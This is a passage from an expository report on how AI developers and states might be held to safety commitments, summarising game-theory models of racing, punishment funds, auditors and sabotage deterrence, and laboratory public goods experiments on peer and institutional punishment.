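Developers might also want a government to impose safety requirements on all of them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. Legal minimums for safety can make the product safer and leave both companies better off than they would be without regulation, because each knows that the other will invest in safety. But a weak minimum that applies only to the second company can lead the first to spend less on safety, making the product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

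### More than two developers

*Voluntary safety commitments* covers only pairs of developers. Han and colleagues expect similar results in races with more developers, but an agreement among several developers needs a rule for what happens when only some of them sign.

One option is for the agreement to take effect only if every developer signs. A developer that refuses then faces a race in which all the others are unsafe, so the incentive to commit is the same as with two developers. But a single refusal releases everyone from the agreement. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, two will reach an agreement 81 per cent of the time and five only 59 per cent. If the agreement instead binds whoever signs, a developer that refuses can outpace all the safe ones and win the race.

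The second problem appears in Gan's model, in which three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In its main example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field if the companies race, and 69 months under a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the reduction in risk is lost. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every company.

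What companies promise matters too. In Han and colleagues' model, safe teams are always slower, but in Gan's model companies can do more safety research and still race. If all three companies in Gan's model had to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on speed would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. These figures depend on an illustrative scenario with a very high starting risk, but they suggest that a promise to slow down would reduce the risk much more than a promise to do more safety work.

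Whether an agreement lasts can also depend on who arranges it. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) compares two arrangements in a five-player public goods game. In one, individual players proposed agreements and paid to set them up. In the other, a central authority proposed them and everyone who joined shared the cost. When at least four of the five players had to join and individuals proposed the agreements, the simulated population spent 42 per cent of the time made up of proposers and 45 per cent made up of various kinds of defector. With a central authority, it spent 97 per cent of the time made up of players who joined and kept their word.

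The difference comes from free-riding. Players who accept agreements but never propose them avoid the set-up cost, so they replace the proposers. With nobody left to propose agreements, defectors take over. A central authority that charges every member prevents this. For AI, this is a reason for a regulator or an industry body to collect the signatures, instead of leaving each company to negotiate with its rivals.

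The central arrangement works only if more than half the group must join. In the example, where the project triples contributions, the fine for cheating has to be at least 0.4 of a contribution. If four of the five members must join, the arrangement can succeed with a total set-up cost of up to about 2.2 contributions, but if only three must join, any set-up cost makes it fail. The model assumes that the authority acts in good faith and has no expenses beyond the set-up cost. The 2017 paper leaves the cost of police and courts for future work.

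Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Evolution of commitment and level of participation in public goods games*, found that groups need more members to commit when cooperation is harder to sustain or agreements cost more. They also found that those proposing an agreement can accept fewer committed members if the agreement is short, but should require more if it will last for many rounds.

Requiring most players to commit matters more for punishment than for rewards. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, placed 10,000 players on a grid, where they played in groups of five with their neighbours. Punishing broken promises greatly increased cooperation only when four or five members had to commit. With lower thresholds, defectors could escape punishment by not committing. When punishment was weak, however, intermediate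 thresholds were best at sustaining some cooperation. Rewards worked about equally well at every threshold. An agreement among AI companies that relies on fines may therefore need nearly all of them to sign before it takes effect, which would also make it easier for one or two companies to block.

### When refusing harms outsiders

Han and colleagues treat refusing to commit at low risk as harmless, or even beneficial, because the two teams earn more by racing, but it may harm the public. If outsiders' losses are counted as in the earlier extension of the race model, precautions are better for everyone combined when the risk is above 0.17, but developers commit only when it is above about 0.33. Between these two levels, refusal spreads even though it leaves people worse off overall.

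A sanction on broken promises cannot prevent this loss because nobody has promised anything, though a sanction on all unsafe development could. When a committer races against a refuser, outsiders are worse off because they face two unsafe developers instead of one.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would bring their choice closer to the public's. At p_r = 0.25, for instance, a developer that refuses to commit would do better by committing if it expected to pay for outsiders' losses after a disaster. The regulator would need to know only the size of the damage afterwards, not the risk in advance. But a disaster in this model wipes out everything the developer has earned, so the money would have to come from insurance or from a deposit made before the race.

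## Models of whether the threat to punish is credible

In the race models above, a team whose strategy is to punish always follows through, and an institution acts on every breach it finds. Real punishers may back down.

### Why bystanders displace punishers

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) simulates 100 players who play a public goods game in groups of five. Each player can contribute 1, which the game triples and divides among the other four, so everyone earns 2 if all contribute. A player can also stay out of the game and earn 1. As in the race models, players copy those who earn more.

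A peer punisher in this game contributes, then gives up 0.7 for each free-rider to reduce that free-rider's payoff by 0.7. Once there are no free-riders left to punish, contributors who leave the punishing to others can become common again by chance, which lets free-riders return.

The alternative is a fund. Its members pay in 0.7 each before the game, and it fines every free-rider 0.7 for each member who paid. The money is gone before anyone offends, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether punishing is worth the cost. If four players in a group have paid into the fund, the fifth earns:

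| What the fifth player does | If the fund fines only free-riders | If it also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but does not pay into the fund | 2 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A fund that fines only free-riders soon loses its members, because anyone who stops paying immediately gains 0.7. In the long run, its supporters dominate the population only one seventh of the time, but practically all the time if the fund also fines non-payers. Peer punishers gain almost nothing from also punishing those who don't punish, because a player's unwillingness to punish stays hidden until there is somebody to punish, whereas a missed payment to a fund is visible immediately. Similarly, a joint auditor of AI companies knows which ones have paid their dues, but a developer that would never report a rival looks like any other until a rival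 misbehaves.

Peer punishment did better in these simulations than its reputation suggests. Peer punishers dominated about 94 per cent of the time, because a population of 100 drifts slowly. They also beat the fund when it fined only free-riders, but lost when it also fined those who didn't pay into it. In a population of ten, however, Sigmund and colleagues' formula for the limiting case has peer punishers dominating only about 67 per cent of the time. That smaller population is closer to the AI race, which few companies lead.

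The fund is stable, but it takes 0.7 from every member in every round, which cuts their income from 2 to 1.3 even if nobody offends. Peer punishment, by contrast, costs nothing once everyone cooperates. How much this matters for AI depends on how much enforcement would cost. An auditor that took a third of the leading developers' income would be very expensive.

Both kinds of punishment also depended on the freedom to stay out. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, free-riders took over, because the first punisher among them loses too much. When players can leave, free-riders with nobody to exploit do so, and a few cooperators can then start again in small groups. A company that leaves the AI race, however, is still exposed to a disaster caused by those who stay in. A public fund may help, because *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) shows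 in a model that payments made in advance can serve as a signal. The fund needs both fines for non-payers and the freedom to stay out only when that signal is absent. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) offers some laboratory support, since most participants chose a fund if it also punished those who did not punish.

### Racing as the punishment

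A threat can be credible without a fund behind it if the punisher would want to carry it out anyway. Fudenberg and Koh study such a threat with two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to full. Safety, meaning alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm is no further along than safety. Once that firm is ahead of safety, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

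At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β (unrelated to the β for imitation in the race model). If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk.

Suppose that the risk is constant, with disasters arriving at rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and that firms discount future profits at rate r. Starting level with each other and with safety, each firm can expect, as a multiple of its current annual profit:

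joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms would get by racing together. If α is 20 per cent a year, β 10 per cent, r 30 per cent and g one half (the same proportions as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples), racing adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so the firms gain from joint restraint once the disaster rate reaches 5 per cent a year. At a disaster rate of 9 per cent, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit and racing about 3.4.

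That both firms would gain does not yet mean that either will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for when it is in each firm's interest to stick to a plan, given what the other does:

| Disaster rate while racing | In the example | Is joint racing stable? | Is joint pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
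| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | No | Yes |

If risk grows with distance from safety, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the growing risk.

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can hold the firms back, because a firm that races gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does. Between the cutoffs, both firms can be kept pacing by the threat that any departure will lead both to race permanently. This threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It remains credible even though racing exposes the punisher to the same disaster, which was the worry about Gan's model of shared danger.

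In the middle region, if both firms are already racing, neither can end the race by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up and then raced again earned about 1.5 per cent less than one that never slowed. The firms need some assurance about each other to stop racing, but they don't need an outside enforcer once they have it. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. The threat to race for ever is no longer credible there, but the firms don't need it to show restraint.

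This analysis counts only the firms' own profits. In the example, they would race at a disaster rate of 4 per cent a year, or a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Anyone who gives weight to the people harmed would want the firms to stop at disaster rates well below the lower cutoff, where their threats against each other do not help. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took social losses into account.

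Restraint can also come too late. A firm that has already run ahead of safety has to forgo growth until safety catches up, and the risk continues while it waits. In the example, with a constant disaster rate of 9 per cent, two firms level with each other would pause if the wait were under about 15 months. If it were longer, they would keep racing, although they would have chosen to keep pace with safety if they had started level with it.

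Secrecy weakens the threat by delaying the rival's response. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, where g is the rival's pace before it responds, as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, a year's delay gives the firm a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. The rival never closes this gap, because once it responds, both firms move at full speed.

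In the example with constant risk, pacing survives a delay of up to about six years if the disaster rate is 9 per cent, but only about ten months if it is 6 per cent. Near the lower cutoff, the firms have little to lose from a race, so even a small head start tempts them. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay, so firms may gain by committing to such access.

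The model probably understates the harm done by secrecy. It assumes that a hidden system produces neither profit nor danger until it is deployed, but AI companies use unreleased systems in their own research, which could lengthen the secret lead and create risks of its own. The model also assumes that firms never misinterpret what they observe. Permanent punishment is poorly suited to an industry where rumours are common, because one false report of a rival's breakthrough would end restraint for good.

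### Sabotage between states

Governments could threaten each other with sabotage as well as with racing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. They expected states to threaten covert interference and cyberattacks first, then strikes on data centres if necessary. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and proposed to stabilise it with agreed steps of escalation, talks about where the limits lie, and inspections.

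The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the incentive to carry out the threat is different. Nuclear retaliation comes too late to save the country that retaliates, whereas sabotage comes before the rival has finished its AI project and, if it succeeds, removes the danger. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal on this ground, arguing that it does not depend on a willingness to take revenge, or even on the victim of the sabotage knowing who was responsible.

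It is hard to say whether a state would carry out a threat to punish a rival. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for deterrence into three steps, with China as the threatened state and the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence works. The inputs are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a threat can be more likely to fail than to work even when each step is probable.

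China might hesitate mainly because missile strikes on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers, especially if the United States had promised to retaliate. Washington might also think China was bluffing. Delaney replies that China could start with cyberattacks, which are already common, and escalate one step at a time, so that each step made the next more believable. This reply holds only while the lower steps do real damage. If better security made AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and hardening would slow a racing state down.

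Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists two conditions for stability: each side can see enough of the other's work, and each can sabotage it. Delaney concludes that a government that wanted this kind of deterrence should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity and build its data centres far from towns and military bases. The weaker cybersecurity would also make its most powerful systems easier to steal.

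A second dispute is about what would trigger the sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event and progress in AI has no equivalent. A state could add computing power gradually and never cross an obvious line. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line. Abecassis says superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that vague limits can also deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power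 grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

The penalty may also be too small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If that is all a state can lose, it risks little more by racing than by obeying, so any chance of avoiding sabotage makes racing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state set on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects and would face harsher measures if it ignored the first ones. Deterrence would then depend on that spending and those harsher measures, which brings back the danger of escalation.

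Sabotage is also poorly targeted at unsafe conduct. A careful developer with a long lead would frighten its rivals as much as a reckless one, perhaps more, since it would be more likely to keep control of what it built. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat at especially risky methods, which would help. But a state that is behind gains from slowing the leader whatever methods the leader uses, and that same state would decide whether a breach had occurred.

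### Who pays the auditor, and for what

If punishers might back down, punishment can be made automatic. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, imagines a consortium of AI developers that share their models with one another. Within 72 hours of a verified breach, the offender would automatically lose access to the shared models and face limits on its computing power. However, the members could still vote to switch the system off when it caught an important developer. Verification also depends on people looking for breaches, and how well they do this depends on how they are paid.

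*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to study auditing. The government sets safety targets and requires every AI company to hire a licensed private auditor with the power to penalise it. A careful auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a careless auditor never catches one. A company that is caught has to slow down, in the main example to half the speed of a safe company. Companies can see how careful their auditor is before they decide how to behave.

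One way to pay auditors is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is a fee that every auditor receives but has to return if it misses an unsafe company. With the payment set at 1.2 in both cases, auditors earn:

| How the companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Fee: careful auditor | Fee: careless auditor |
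|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because companies in the dilemma zone learn to behave that way. Under a bounty, a careful auditor deters the companies, so it finds no breaches and earns nothing. A bigger bounty would not help. At 2 instead of 1.2, careful auditing would be profitable only until the companies noticed and reformed. In the simulations, auditors stopped auditing carefully and companies stayed unsafe. Bounties may also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent breaches, especially when real ones are rare.

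The fee rewards auditors for deterring unsafe development, so careful auditors became common in the dilemma zone, though not universal. As the first row of the table shows, if companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a careless auditor keeps the whole fee and avoids the expense of careful auditing. Once companies make a habit of safety, auditors therefore become complacent and unsafe development returns, much as it does when cooperators lose the ability to punish.

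Taking back the fee requires the government to find out what the auditor missed. In the model it always does. Suppose instead that it learns of a missed breach only some of the time. For careful auditing to pay when companies watch their auditor, the calculation is then

fee × chance that the government finds out > 1.

A fee of 1.2 is enough only if the government discovers more than 83 per cent of the breaches that auditors miss. If it discovers half, the fee has to exceed 2. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs strong monitoring of its own, and they see private auditors as an addition to public regulation. Accidents will reveal some of the auditors' failures, but they are a bad way to detect careless auditing of the most dangerous systems.

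Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government regulator that catches offenders at the same rate. The government regulator removes unsafe development from the dilemma zone entirely but causes far more over-regulation outside it. Private auditors give up where they cannot deter anyone, because they would lose their fees, and when risk is low this is the right choice by the model's measure. The comparison assumes that the government regulator is always diligent, although its staff could grow complacent too. They also find that when unsafe development does a lot of harm to outsiders, over-regulation hardly matters and the case for an inspector who never gives up is stronger.

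Auditors could be hard to find, because they might lose their income over one missed breach. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they may also prefer lenient ones. Bova and colleagues compare complacent auditors with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8. They suggest that private auditors could also enforce companies' voluntary safety agreements, since a promise is more credible when somebody is likely to notice a breach.

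## Experiments on punishment by peers

The models of peer punishment assume that someone will give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Researchers have measured this willingness in laboratory experiments since the 1980s.

### The early experiments

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied a shared resource, such as a fishery, that people can ruin by taking too much. Some of their groups could only talk, some could only sanction one another, and some talked once and could then sanction one another repeatedly. The same people played together throughout, without knowing when the game would end, and they could learn who had behaved well. Punishing an overuser might therefore benefit the punisher later.

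Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to remove that motive. Their 112 participants, students of subjects other than economics, played the four-player public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the same four people stayed together, and in others the groups changed every round. Players never learned who had punished them, and the columns showing the others' contributions changed order between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation even in a fixed group. Participants earned $34 on average for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up, so each round was worth about a dollar.

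| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round without punishment, 75 per cent of players in the changing groups and 53 per cent in the fixed groups gave nothing. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of players in the fixed groups gave everything. Contributions jumped as soon as a session switched to the version with punishment, so the threat raised them before anyone had been punished.

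A player in a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two-thirds of that player's income for the round. Players who were punished after keeping some of their tokens gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

In the fixed groups, the penalty depended on how far a player fell below the others' average, but not on how high that average was. Peers enforced whatever standard their group had arrived at. An AI developer that tested its systems for a week would stand out if its rivals tested for a month, but not if they also tested for a week. In *Reciprocity*, a critical review of this research, Guala (2012) adds that costly punishment can even sustain a harmful custom if enough people are ready to punish anyone who departs from it.

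### Why people punish strangers

Players in the changing groups had less than a 0.05 per cent chance of meeting the same three people in the next round, but they still paid to punish, even in the last round. Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no two participants could meet twice, and contributions were similar. They used the same rule in a well-known 2002 experiment, where, as Elster (2005) observes, nobody had any reason to punish for the sake of a reputation.

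Fehr and Gächter tested their idea that anger drives the punishment by asking 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs when the others had contributed between 14 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median anger was 6. When the others had contributed only 3 to 7 francs, it was 4. People who imagined being the free-rider expected slightly more anger than the others reported feeling, which would make the threat of punishment more effective.

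Second-order free-riding may also be less of a problem among people than among the models' simulated players. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, sorted participants by their disposition to cooperate and found that free riders in the game did not leave the punishing to others.

The experiments show that individuals will punish at a loss to themselves when a few dollars are at stake and they alone decide. It is unclear how much of this carries over to companies. Executives get angry too, but they answer to investors, who may ask why the company is spending money to correct a rival when another company could do it.

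### Contributions and earnings

Punishment costs both sides money, so higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings. In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's players earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, and the changing groups by the ninth. In the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20 per cent in the fixed groups and about 10 per cent in the changing groups. If punishment had cost nothing, the higher contributions would have raised earnings by about 41 and 30 per cent, so the cost of punishment still took up half of the gain or more.

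In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of when punishment improves players' welfare. Most earlier experiments changed one feature of the game at a time, but Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. They ran each version with and without punishment and recruited about 7,100 participants online.

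Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, in line with the 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange. But it lowered earnings, after punishment costs, from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. In a second wave, with 20 new versions of the game, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied widely between versions. In one of the new versions, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81.

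These results look worse for punishment than Fehr and Gächter's, probably in part because there was less free-riding to prevent. Players already gave 73 per cent of their tokens without punishment, compared with 19 to 38 per cent in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, so the costs of punishing were harder to recover.

Whether players could talk mattered most. Alsobay and colleagues built a statistical model to predict earnings under punishment, then scrambled one feature of the game at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. Scrambling the information about chat raised it by 60 per cent. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether tokens started in the common project or in private accounts, raised it by 18 per cent. The experiment did not establish why chat mattered, but players who can talk may agree on what deserves punishment and who will do it. Longer games made punishment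 more worthwhile only if players could talk, perhaps because a group with an agreed standard seldom has to enforce it. Punishment also did better when players could reward one another.

The effect-to-cost ratio, which earlier researchers had studied closely, made almost no difference to the predictions over a range from 1 to 4. Alsobay and colleagues caution that their model may not have captured its influence. But the payoffs in Fehr and Gächter's game suggest why that influence could be small. Suppose that three contributors take 12 tokens from a lone free-rider, which is everything the free-rider gained by not contributing. At a ratio of 1, the punishers also spend 12 tokens, so the group loses 24. If the free-rider then contributes everything, the group earns 12 tokens more each round and recovers its loss in two rounds. At a ratio of 4, the punishers spend only 3 tokens, so the group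 loses 15 and recovers in a little over one round. If the game lasts more than a few rounds, this difference matters far less than whether the free-rider starts contributing, although real free-riders mostly raise their contributions gradually.

Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results for the 20 new versions. Each group's average forecast was barely better than guessing the overall average for every version, and none of the 553 people beat the statistical model. Evidently, knowing which conditions help or hurt punishment is not enough to predict their combined effect.

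### Antisocial punishment and revenge

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The researchers classed punishment as antisocial when the target had given at least as much as the punisher.

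| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. When everybody could punish, they contributed little more than half as much as the Boston students. Across the 16 cities, the gap between the highest and lowest average contribution was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and did not differ significantly in the other five.

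People punished free-riders to a broadly similar extent in every city. The cities differed mainly in how much people punished cooperators, and groups contributed less where this antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90). In those cities, low contributors had less reason to give more, since they might lose money either way, and they also responded less to punishment.

Revenge explains part of this. In most cities, players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. They could not tell who had punished them, but may have guessed that it was the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, such as resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad, and a desire to finish ahead. Punishment destroyed three of the target's tokens for each one spent, so punishing anyone gained the punisher two tokens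 relative to the target for every token spent.

Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging and where the rule of law was weaker. Sixteen cities are too few to show much about the cause. Otto (2026) concludes from the wider literature that culture explains most of the differences between countries in such experiments, while Alsobay and colleagues point to recent evidence that the design of an experiment may matter more than who takes part. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work best alongside good courts and police and do not replace them.

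Fehr and Gächter, like Herrmann and colleagues, kept punishers anonymous, which gave the punishers some protection from retaliation. Guala's review, drawing on Nikiforakis (2008) and Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), reports that about a quarter of sanctions led to revenge in the few experiments where players could retaliate directly. In those experiments, cooperation declined much as it does without punishment, and earnings were among the lowest in any public goods experiment. Alsobay and colleagues provide some evidence the other way, since revealing who had punished whom was not among the features that mattered most in their study. However, their players could respond only by punishing in a later round, when they also had new contributions to judge.

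### Mistakes about who offended

In nearly all these experiments, players knew exactly what everyone else had contributed. *Reciprocity and uncertainty* (2012), a commentary on *Reciprocity*, suggests that people in experiments punish less when they are unsure what others did or intended.

Errors would do damage even if people went on punishing. The rules of the public goods game allow a rough calculation, though no experiment lies behind it. Suppose that players misread one another with probability e, taking a contributor for a free-rider or the reverse, and impose a total penalty P on anyone who seems to be free-riding. Contributing costs a player 12 tokens and lowers the chance of the penalty from 1 − e to e. It is therefore worth contributing when

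(1 − 2e) × P > 12.

With Herrmann and colleagues' ratio of three to one, each mistaken penalty also costs the punishers a third of P. Even if everybody contributes, these mistakes eat into the 12 tokens that each player gains from cooperation:

| Chance of misreading a player | Penalty needed to deter | Share of the gain lost to mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 tokens | None |
| 10% | 15 | 17% |
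| 20% | 20 | 44% |
| 30% | 30 | All of it |

As monitoring gets less accurate, the penalty needed to deter free-riding rises and more of it falls on the innocent. At an error rate of 30 per cent, a group that deters free-riding completely is no better off than one in which nobody contributes. The calculation leaves out anger at unfair punishment, which would presumably leave the group even worse off.

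### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

Guala accepts that people punish at a loss in experiments but doubts that this sustains cooperation elsewhere. Experiments often leave players no other way to show disapproval, and they shelter punishers from the consequences. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, people mostly rely on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which do the punishers little harm. Guala cites Polly Wiessner's record of 171 episodes of punishment among bushmen in Botswana. About 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers, even counting soured relationships, and none led to serious injury.

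When people in these societies do impose a material penalty, they tend to act together. Guala retells Colin Turnbull's account of Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in central Congo who secretly moved his net in front of everyone else's. The others mocked him, one of them invited him to leave the group, and then they took his meat and ate it. Cephu was too outnumbered to retaliate, and the meat was not wasted, unlike the tokens deducted in an experiment.

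Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replies that the field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a part outside the laboratory too. A threat that works is hard to observe because nobody has to carry it out. Guala (2012), in *Strong reciprocity is real*, concedes that a lack of evidence does not rule out costly punishment, but maintains that nobody has shown that it works in practice.

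Guala's argument supports sanctions that many AI companies impose together, with little burden on each, such as shutting an offender out of a joint project. Cephu gave in because his own band of three or four families was too small to hunt alone. A leading AI developer needs its rivals much less, so excluding it would work only if it lost something it could not build or buy elsewhere.

### Conditions among a handful of AI developers

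Experts did so badly at predicting the results of 20 simple games that a checklist of conditions can't be relied on to predict the outcome in an industry. Several of the conditions are fairly clear, however.

The leading AI developers are few, deal with one another for years, and can talk, although competition law limits what they may agree to. In the large experiment, talking did more than anything else to make punishment worthwhile, and longer games helped groups that could talk. When there are few developers, it is also harder for one to leave the punishing to others unnoticed, but Alsobay and colleagues did not find group size important.

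Peer punishment is less promising when unsafe conduct is hidden. In laboratory experiments, players see every contribution as soon as the round ends, but an AI developer may never learn that a rival cut its testing short, or may hear an inaccurate account from a disgruntled former employee. An error rate of 20 or 30 per cent seems plausible for such judgements. Outside evaluators could lower it if developers trusted their reports.

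The punisher would also be easy to identify. Publicly accusing a rival or ending a partnership reveals who is responsible, and with five companies in the field, even an anonymous complaint to a regulator leaves few suspects. The rival can respond in kind, because any developer that moves fast has probably cut some corner that others could report. Experiments that allow direct retaliation are therefore a better guide than Fehr and Gächter's, and much less encouraging.

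AI developers also stand to gain from a rival's loss, a motive that most players of the public goods game lack. Most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, and students in Boston and Chengdu did relatively little antisocial punishment, but this offers little reassurance because the companies' incentive comes from the market rather than from temperament. Developers might well be eager to punish, but they would have reason to target whichever rival threatened them most, however careful it was. The accused could also dismiss even an honest complaint as a competitor's tactic.

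Delay could also do more harm in an AI race than in the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter's groups went through several costly rounds before the threat of punishment was established firmly enough for its benefits to exceed its costs. Students who lose a few tokens can start again a minute later, but AI developers might be releasing systems that could do serious harm while they learn which threats their rivals mean.

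## Experiments comparing peer and institutional punishment

In the experiments of the previous section, players who wanted to punish a free-rider had to do it themselves. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran an experiment in which players could instead pay into a shared punishment fund. According to *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), the player who contributed least to the common project lost twice the amount the group had paid into the fund. Contributions to the project rose, even though each player's contribution benefited only the others.

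Fining only the lowest contributor gives everyone a reason to avoid being the lowest, so a modest fund can influence the whole group. Andreoni and Gee made a similar proposal, to punish only the worst offender, which Traulsen and colleagues mention as more efficient than the fund they tested. A regulator with few inspectors might likewise focus on the least careful AI developer.

Yamagishi's players could punish only through a fund, so the experiment could not test whether people prefer a fund to punishment by peers, or which leaves them better off. Later experiments offered both methods.

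### A fund or one's peers

In the model by Sigmund and colleagues, a punishment fund survives only if it fines both free-riders and those who do not pay for the fund. Here, a strict fund fines both groups, and a lenient fund fines only free-riders. Traulsen and colleagues tested the prediction with groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join a game that multiplied each €0.50 contribution by 3.1 and shared the result among everyone who had joined. If all five contributed and nobody paid for punishment, each gained €1.05.

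A peer punisher paid €0.50 per free-rider to take €1 from each. Supporters of the fund, which the instructions called "police", paid €0.50 before they knew what anyone had contributed. Every free-rider then lost €1 for each supporter. Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only the fund, and eight had both. For the first ten rounds of the main game, only free-riders faced punishment. For the last fifteen, contributors who had not punished also faced it.

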